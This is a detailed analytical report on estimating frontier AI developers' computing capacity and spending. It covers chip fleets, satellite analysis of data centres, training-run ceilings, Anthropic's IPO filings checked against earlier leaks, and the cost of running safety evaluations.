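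Peak 8-bit speed is also an imperfect measure of chip performance. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference arose because newer chips also have better memory and faster links. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how much newer chips speed up text generation in reinforcement learning.

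### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. It rents nearly all of this from cloud companies, mostly on multi-year contracts. In its AI Chip Users model, published in September 2026, Epoch AI therefore assumes that chips stay in OpenAI's fleet once they arrive. It also assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year powers the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

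OpenAI didn't say whether its figures mean IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability, partly because the other reading would imply a surprisingly low total of just over one million H100-equivalents. The estimate therefore depends a little on what Epoch expected to find. The delay between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first use is also uncertain, and Epoch puts it at half a quarter to two quarters. A longer delay means fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were the efficient new ones.

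A second model starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converts those totals into spending rates at the end of each year and divides each rate by the price per GPU-hour.

| Date | H100-equivalents from power (90% interval) | H100-equivalents from spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
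| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two estimates for 2025 are 6% apart, but for 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate. Epoch AI trusts the power model more, because a yearly total doesn't show how fast a company was spending in December. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it was running at about $10 billion a year by the end of 2024, or $3 an hour for each of 384,000 H100-equivalents. H100s rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 but little more than $2 by late 2024, so the two estimates would agree if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under long contracts. Some of the spending may also have gone on services other than chips. Rounding also affects the 2024 estimate more, since an error of 0.05 gigawatts is 8% of that year's 0.6 but less than 3% of the 1.9 for 2025.

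The close match for 2025 is partly luck. The upper bound of each method's interval is about twice the lower bound, and the spending model has to extrapolate to cover the end of its final year.

The two methods are still fairly independent. A wrong guess about the mix of chips would change the power estimate considerably but would hardly affect the spending estimate, because different chips rent for similar prices per unit of computing power. In an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, H100s and GB200s both rented for about $1.30 an hour per H100-equivalent. But the power figures came from OpenAI, and the spending totals presumably did too, through the press. Both probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that including these chips could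 add around 25%. If they belong in the total, both estimates are too low, and comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

Nvidia's annual report provides a weak third check. It attributes a "meaningful amount" of revenue to cloud purchases by one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI was using about 13% of all the capacity Nvidia had ever sold. That share is consistent with "meaningful amount", but so are many others.

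### Anthropic, a harder case

The only power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from an OpenAI memo to investors. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so any bias probably makes the figure too low. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because it lists the makes of chip the company uses without giving the share of each or any figure in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

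In 2025 Anthropic used Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100-equivalents, compared with about 977 for a mixture of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Epoch assumes that Trainium2 accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's power and estimates a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Uncertainty about total power affects this estimate much more than uncertainty about the Trainium2 share. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

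Evidence from Amazon's data centres supports the assumed share. Amazon said in October 2025 that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). At Epoch's estimate of 871 watts per chip, those chips would draw 0.87 gigawatts, or 62% of the 1.4 gigawatts. They would provide about 660,000 H100-equivalents, not counting Anthropic's TPUs or Nvidia chips.

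Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than its estimated power does. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, although its estimated power was about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI says Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or less efficient, or the two figures may use different accounting.

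Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. It spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $7.3 billion over the whole year, according to its filing as reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so it spent $5 billion in the second half. OpenAI's spending was also growing, and if it grew smoothly, it reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by December. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion. That is 50% of OpenAI's rate, so late growth explains only about a quarter of the gap between 42% and 75%.

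Less efficient chips don't explain much either, because in Epoch's models Anthropic's fleet provides only about 3% less capacity per megawatt than OpenAI's. The remaining explanations are cheaper chips or an error in one of the figures. If the chips are cheaper, Anthropic would have to pay about a third less than OpenAI per unit of power, which is believable for chips that Amazon and Google design themselves. If it paid OpenAI's price per H100-equivalent, its spending would correspond to about 850,000 H100-equivalents, almost the bottom of Epoch's interval.

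This also makes Anthropic's growth hard to measure. No power figure exists for the end of 2024, so Epoch based its estimate of 209,000 H100-equivalents for that date on spending alone. Comparing that with the estimate of 1.19 million a year later suggests 5.7-fold growth, but comparing it with the spending-based estimate of 850,000 suggests about fourfold growth.

### Following the chips from the factory

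Google and Meta own most of their chips, so analysts can start from chip sales. For Nvidia, they divide reported revenue by estimated prices for each type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes these as its most reliable estimates, because Nvidia has also disclosed some shipment totals, and its estimates for Amazon's Trainium as the least reliable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership then divides each year's chips among the buyers, using outside analysts' estimates of each company's share, adjusted for the companies' reported spending on equipment.

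Some of the chips sold are not yet running, because installation takes time. Chipmakers worldwide had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Delays can also affect a whole generation of chips, as when overheating racks held up many GB200 installations for months in early 2025.

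A large company uses only part of its chip fleet for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that 69% of them were running, and that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had access to 46% of those running. The 46% figure is largely guesswork. Google has said that about half its AI computing serves its cloud business, but that business includes both outside customers and companies using DeepMind's models.

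| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Chip sales and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Chip sales and a guessed share |
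| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Known data centres |

The interval is narrowest for SpaceXAI, which had nearly all its chips at two well-documented sites, and widest for the two laboratories inside larger companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead over DeepMind, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed.

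These totals go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than DeepMind's whole estimated fleet nine months earlier.

### Buildings seen from above

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much power the centre can use. Analysts count the cooling units in high-resolution satellite images and measure their fans. Epoch AI converts those measurements into cooling capacity using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then calculates IT power from that capacity.

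For one building with seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, compared with about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow stated in a permit. Where the model could only be compared with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, its results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it using the same reference data. Overall, Epoch judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

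Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the method doesn't work on them. Substations, company statements and permits for backup generators also help in estimating power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

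The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Analysts may not know which AI company is renting the chips, even at a site they have measured well.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Analysts can estimate a data center's power capacity without the owner's cooperation, as they did for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded one group because it had few cooling towers and so was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. In the other two, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, and used a cooling model to estimate the IT power of these four at 286 megawatts. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero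 no los chips*, they checked this figure against estimates based on the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

Cottier and Bye checked whether the buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured ghost images around the fans, which show that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page lists one building in operation by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. These dates are only as precise as the gaps between images allow. The second building was under a crane on 5 March and running on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between.

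Satellite images don't show how full the racks are, so Epoch used the occupancy rate reported for the whole Horinger district, about 76%. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings to 216 megawatts, of which the three already running account for 170.

Satellites can't identify the chips either, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start work four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these come to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about half the figure for OpenAI's fleet. An analyst who assumed OpenAI's mix of chips would have estimated about 152,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the interval.

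As a check, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold. This shows the estimate is possible, but the check isn't independent evidence, because the same sales data helped produce the estimate.

The chip count is less certain than the conclusion that Horinger is much smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and would have only about 12% even at the top of the interval. Even a rough comparison like this could be useful to governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using satellite images as one way to check compliance with future agreements on AI. But the images don't show whether the chips at Horinger are training a model, serving customers or doing something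 else.

### How much one run could have used

A company's computing capacity limits how much computation it could have used for a single model. An analyst can calculate this limit by applying the hardware formula (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation) to the chips that one run could have used.

Suppose OpenAI used 20% of its end-of-2025 fleet, or 348,000 H100-equivalents, for a single 90-day training run and reached 30% of peak 8-bit speed. The run would use about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Uncertainty about the size of the fleet gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the survey's 2025 rental prices, the run would cost about $1 billion to $1.2 billion.

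This is a ceiling for any run that used at most a fifth of the fleet for at most 90 days. It isn't an estimate, because power data don't show that OpenAI ever did such a run. Serving customers took about half of its computing in 2025. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of its R&D spending in 2024. If that share held in 2025, all the year's final runs together used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the ceiling for the single hypothetical run.

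A training run may not have its chips full time. According to Albergotti, Anthropic trained on part of its Trainium2 fleet in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed the chips. A run with eight hours a day would do a third as much computation in 90 days as one running full time. The ceiling also depends on number format. A run using 16-bit arithmetic would need 60% utilisation to reach 30% of the 8-bit peak, well above Meta's best of 43% with Llama 3.1. At a more ordinary 40%, the ceiling falls to 1.1 × 10²⁷.

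A ceiling is more useful for testing claims that seem too high, such as the forecast of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's entire fleet could have produced only about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at the same 30%. By the middle of 2025, shortly before OpenAI released the model, the fleet had perhaps doubled, but a 90-day run of the forecast size would have needed just over half of it. That is more than was left for all research and training after serving customers. A six-month run would have needed only about a quarter of the fleet, so the ceiling makes the forecast doubtful but doesn't rule it out.

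For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's stated chip count is a better starting point than the size of its fleet. A hundred thousand Grace Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, and at 30% of peak they would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 30 days. Satellite images can show that a site is running, but not when one model's training stopped and another's began, so the length of the run has to come from OpenAI or a leak.

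## Evidence from leaks and company accounts

Leaked documents have revealed more about how much AI companies spend than about how long their training runs last. For years, most of what outsiders knew about Anthropic's spending came from leaks. Anthropic then applied to sell shares on the stock market, and its prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. It gives the company's total spending on computing, which outsiders can use to check the earlier leaks.

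### What each document measures

Leaked investor documents usually contain a company's own forecasts, written to persuade people to invest. A year's figures may have been written before the year ended, and they may describe the outcome the company hoped for.

A prospectus is the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It contains past accounts, a list of major contracts and a long section on risks. In the United States, an auditor checks the annual accounts but usually not the latest quarterly ones, and investors can sue over serious errors.

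*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained leaked copies of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft. That is a little under $17 billion, near the $16.3 billion of cloud spending used in one of the estimates of OpenAI's fleet. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because OpenAI has other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for things besides computing. An audit also only tests whether a company recorded its costs properly, and doesn't assign them to particular models.

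Suppliers' filings reveal the price of individual contracts. SpaceX, which rents out AI supercomputers, disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By October, Anthropic's filing put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies had presumably expanded the deal since May. An analyst still using the May figure in October would have underestimated this cost by a factor of about 2.5.

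Net loss, the most quoted number in such documents, is the least useful for estimating costs. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that the notes become more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rises, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes these changes, was $693 million.

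### Spending and commitments

Anthropic records computing costs as the capacity becomes available to it, so a contract for chips that arrive in 2029 adds nothing to its 2026 expenses. The company lists such contracts separately as commitments.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Its commitments came to $895.4 billion, almost 48 times as much. Only $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September, and about half after 2030.

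Press reports have given several totals for these commitments. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* put them at $518 billion, based on a draft prospectus that circulated in September. The New York Times counted $807 billion in the October filing, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. The $895.4 billion comes from an amendment of 2 November. The totals differ partly because Anthropic signed new contracts during these months and partly because they cover different things. The amendment's figure leaves out a plan to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar commitment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Tom's Hardware included that plan in its total of $782 billion to $807 billion. The difference between two totals therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic committed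 in the meantime.

Some of the money may never be paid, because either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. However, Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

Commitments give a rough idea of future spending. The $69.8 billion due within a year is 77% more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. But payments can fall due before or after the company records the expense, and it will probably buy more capacity in the meantime.

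Buying chips instead of renting them further widens the gap between when a company pays and when it records the expense. Anthropic has begun to buy chips and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. The company pays for the chips at once but amortises the cost over several years in its accounts, so the recorded expense isn't directly comparable with a rival's rental bills.

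### How much of Anthropic's computing served customers

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. It runs its chips as a single pool for training, research and customers, and doesn't disclose how it divides them. Tom's Hardware estimated the part that didn't serve customers by subtraction:

training, research and internal use ≥ total − cost of revenue − free access

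$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

Cost of revenue is what Anthropic spends on serving paying customers. Free access is Tom's Hardware's estimate of the most Anthropic could have spent on people who use Claude without paying. Both amounts are maximums, so the remainder after subtracting them is a minimum. For example, if a tenth of the cost of revenue were support staff or other non-computing costs, the remainder would rise to $6.17 billion. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion.

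The calculation depends on how Anthropic chooses to allocate the cost of chips that train models at night and serve customers by day, and of chips that sit idle. If Anthropic assigns idle time to research, the remainder includes computing capacity that nobody used.

The remainder also includes work that isn't training. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily, and the company says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Calling the $5.93 billion "training cost" would count that text generation as training.

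The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 gives $1.20 billion, about half of the computing bill. A year later, the share was at least 66%. Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it had, so it could have sold them some of the capacity it kept for itself. Low demand therefore doesn't explain the increase.

### The third quarter

The November amendment added figures for the three months to September, when computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year. On 18 November, Epoch AI put the annualised rate at close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. It found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

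An annualised rate is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, so it can be far from what a company spent in any actual year. Anthropic's filings show spending of $7.33 billion in 2025, including $4.38 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter. Adding that quarter to the first nine months of 2026 gives $21.8 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, little more than half the annualised rate.

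Part of the jump came from higher prices. Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it said was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. If all of that spending fell in the third quarter, it was half the quarter's computing bill. If it also cost 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, the quarter's computing would have cost $8.2 billion at long-contract prices. An analyst who divided the actual bill by a long-contract price would then overestimate the number of chips by a fifth.

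### What the filing leaves out

Anthropic's accounts combine all its models. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the October filing has no line for an individual model. It also doesn't separate final training runs from experiments, because Anthropic doesn't disclose that split.

In the September draft, Anthropic also didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, although it told investors that the returns on that spending were unclear, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Filing*. The published breakdown of the October version has no line for safety research or safety evaluation either. The computing for safety tests is presumably included in the $5.93 billion, and the testers' pay in staff costs. Even a $50 million testing programme would be only 0.6% of the half-year's computing bill, too little to detect from changes in the total.

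The October filing also had many blanks, including third-quarter revenue and Anthropic's total commitments. Companies often fill these in later, as Anthropic did after a week. Mowshowitz rejects the suggestion that Anthropic was hiding a weak quarter, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing.

### Checking the leaks against the accounts

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's computing costs at $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. For the 2025 figure, it added training and customer service costs based on projections that The Information published in December 2025. Training was projected to cost $4.1 billion. Projected revenue was $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers would cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion.

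The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for 2025, so the leak-based figure was 7% too low. Reuters describes the 2025 total as a threefold increase, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024. Epoch's figure of $2.5 billion is consistent with that, because "threefold" is rounded.

Leaks about 2026 can be checked in the same way. Reports had put Anthropic's computing costs for the first quarter at around $3 billion. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, 2.08 times computing costs, so those costs were $5.56 billion. Subtracting that from the half-year total for computing leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Before Anthropic filed its third-quarter accounts, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gave revenue of $16.8 billion, or $1.70 for each dollar spent on computing. That implies computing costs of $9.88 billion, almost exactly the figure in the accounts.

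| Anthropic figure | Leak or press report | Prospectus | Error of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | Within rounding |
| Computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Computing, first quarter of 2026 | About $3 billion | About $3.4 billion | 12% too low |
| Computing, third quarter of 2026 | $9.88 billion | $9.86 billion | Less than 1% |
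| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.59 billion | 2% too low |
| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |

The large error in total expenses comes mostly from differing definitions. Epoch estimated the total by adding projected revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion, but that loss excluded interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often exclude share-based pay from such figures too, whereas the prospectus counts all operating expenses. The Information also called the projections "optimistic", so they probably understated costs.

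These leaks were accurate enough to estimate computing costs to within about 10%, whereas estimates of a single training run can be wrong by a factor of two or three. This accuracy was easier to achieve because most of the leaks appeared near or after the end of the period they described, when the company already knew most of its computing costs. A forecast for the following year could be much less accurate. The leaks also all concern one company, and nobody has published a similar comparison for OpenAI.

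The split between training and serving is harder to check. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on serving paying customers, which left it a margin of 12%. To reach the leaked margin of 40% for the whole year, it would have needed a margin of about 50% from July to December. That is plausible, since its margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, but other splits are plausible too.

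A leaked supplier bill gives a precise figure for what a company paid that supplier, but it doesn't cover payments to others. In *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron reported that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business $1.35 billion in 2024. Anthropic had reportedly spent $1.5 billion that year on training alone, so Amazon's bill couldn't be the whole cost. Zitron guessed that Anthropic spent a similar amount with Google, which would bring the total to $2.7 billion, about a tenth more than the prospectus implies.

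The guess would have been less accurate a year later. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*, quoting Zitron, reports that Anthropic paid Amazon $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Doubling that gives $5.3 billion, 21% above the filed total. Treating Amazon's bill as the full cost would have given a figure 39% below it.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The January 2026 prospectuses of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai give more detail about research computing. Epoch AI compared their figures with the leaked projections for Anthropic. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

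| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 (30%) | 134 (43%) | 120 (38%) |

The amounts aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods. Z.ai appears to have spent 29% more than MiniMax on R&D compute, but in six months instead of nine. At those rates, Z.ai would spend $366 million a year, nearly twice MiniMax's $189 million. Percentages avoid this problem, but a company that does a large training run in a six-month period will show a higher R&D share than it would over two years.

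The accounting differs as well. The totals for the Chinese companies include share-based pay, and Epoch leaves out financing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities. Anthropic's $9.7 billion is based on its projected loss before depreciation, so it is too small for a fair comparison. Using the $12.65 billion from the prospectus, $4.1 billion of R&D compute would be 32% of expenses. Even if all the compute missing from the leak went to R&D, the share would be 37%. Anthropic therefore spent a clearly smaller share on R&D compute than either Chinese company, a difference the table does not show.

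Much of that gap comes from the cost of serving customers. Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on R&D compute, and only 3% of its expenses went to serving customers. As a company's sales grow, serving customers takes up a larger share of its expenses, so the R&D share falls even if research spending doesn't. Applying Z.ai's 59% to a company with Anthropic's revenue would greatly overestimate its spending on R&D compute.

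### From a company total to one model

A company's computing bill for a given period sets an upper limit on the cost of any one model it trained in that period. No run that Anthropic started and finished in the first half of 2026 could have cost more than $8.95 billion in recorded expenses. If the cost of revenue was all computing, subtracting it lowers the limit to about $6.6 billion.

That limit is too high to rule out much. Final training runs took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and between 12% and 23% at Z.ai and MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was between 10% and 23%, its final runs in the half-year cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion in total. Anthropic sells several models, so any one of them would have cost less. These shares come from other companies, two of them far smaller than Anthropic, so the range could be wrong.

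Anthropic's total computing costs for 2024 allow a slightly better test of Dario Amodei's two remarks about training costs. At the $51 million estimated earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have accounted for about 2% of the total. That is consistent with his description of its cost, but the total would be equally consistent with a cost of $300 million. A single run at close to $1 billion, his figure for 2024, would have accounted for about 40% of the total, or two-thirds of what Anthropic reportedly spent on training. That isn't impossible, but he was more likely describing another company's run or the price of the hardware.

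Development also crosses accounting periods. A model that Anthropic released in September may have used chips in the spring and relied on experiments from the previous year. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it whether or not demand appears. A run on chips that would otherwise have been idle therefore adds nothing to the company's expenses, but an accountant would normally still assign the run a share of those expenses.

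To calculate a run's share of a company's computing costs, an analyst needs to know what fraction of the company's total chip time it used. If a run had used 5% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, at the average price, it would have cost about $450 million. Anthropic's filing gives the total, but only Anthropic knows the percentage.

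## What safety evaluations cost

Company accounts don't list safety tests separately, so outsiders have to estimate the cost of testing from its parts, as they do for a training run. The computing is spread over thousands of separate rollouts, and people do much of the other work.

### A cost model

For tests that a model takes without human help, the running cost is:

running cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + test environment)

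Other costs don't depend on the number of rollouts. Someone has to design the tasks, experts try to break the model's safeguards, and people may have to attempt the same tasks so that the model's score can be compared with theirs.

The token term needs the most care. In most of these tests the model works as an agent. It takes a step, such as running a command, reads the result and decides on the next step. At every step it reads the whole history of the rollout again, so the amount it reads grows with the square of the number of steps:

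total input = tokens added per step × steps × (steps + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 200-step rollout uses 40.2 million input tokens, of which only 0.4 million are new. Providers can store (cache) the tokens that the model has already processed and charge less for them. At $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones, this rollout's input would cost about $161 without caching and about $18 with it.

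Real evaluations show the same imbalance. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of long web searches, input made up 98% of the tokens used for searching. Its $2,943 budget assumes no caching. Grading the results with other models took 13% of the tokens but 38% of the money, because the grading models produced far more output relative to their input, and output tokens cost more.

An outsider who knows exactly how many tokens a safety test used, but not how many were cached, can still misestimate its cost by about a factor of ten. A test with 1,000 rollouts (for example, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks) of 100 million tokens each would cost $400,000 at $4 per million tokens. If nearly all the tokens were cached input at a tenth of that price, it would cost about $40,000.

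Some evaluators limit money instead of tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested agents on attacking and defending computer systems, set a maximum cost per run and recorded spending throughout each run. This made it possible to calculate how often a model would have succeeded under any lower limit. If a developer published such a limit, outsiders could multiply it by the number of runs to get an upper bound on the token bill.

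### List prices and free access

A developer testing its own model doesn't pay the list price. At Anthropic's 85% margin, serving a dollar's worth of tokens costs the company about 15 cents. If the same margin applied to every kind of token, the $400,000 test would cost Anthropic $60,000 and the $40,000 version would cost $6,000. But Anthropic's chips are so scarce that using them for tests means turning away paying customers, so the list price is a better measure of what the company gives up.

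Outside testers' accounts understate what evaluations cost because they leave out tokens the testers didn't pay for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. It would have higher costs if it paid list prices, but only METR and the companies could calculate how much higher.

Donated model access can be worth more than a tester's cash budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, along with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This isn't an evaluation budget, because the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. If the credits are valued at list prices and providing them costs the companies 15% of those prices, £200 million in credits would cost them about £30 million.

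### What agent benchmarks have cost

The best public cost data come from capability benchmarks, which measure how well models do useful work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project, tested nine models on nine benchmarks. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or $1.84 each. An independent repeat of the tests cost $46,000.

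The average conceals enormous variation. This table gives the cost of putting one agent through a whole benchmark, as compiled by Hugging Face.

| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research tasks (chips only) | $140–$840 |
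| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Model prices explain part of the spread. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens, compared with $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cost also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks.

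Spending more on an evaluation doesn't reliably produce a higher score. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. An outsider therefore can't infer the cost of a test from its score.

HAL ran each combination once, which is not enough for a reliable score. Eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. Errors in the test environment, which affected around 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks, also add to the cost. An evaluator who discarded those runs and repeated them until none hit an error would need about 1.7 times as many runs.

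These benchmarks help explain what drives the cost of safety tests, but they are a poor guide to the amount. Caching, scaffolds, grading and repeat runs affect the cost in the same way whether the task is booking a flight or breaking into a network. The benchmarks' token counts per attempt can't be applied to safety tests, because evaluators looking for dangerous abilities try to measure the most a model can do, which usually takes longer rollouts than a leaderboard allows.

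### How many tokens a safety test needs

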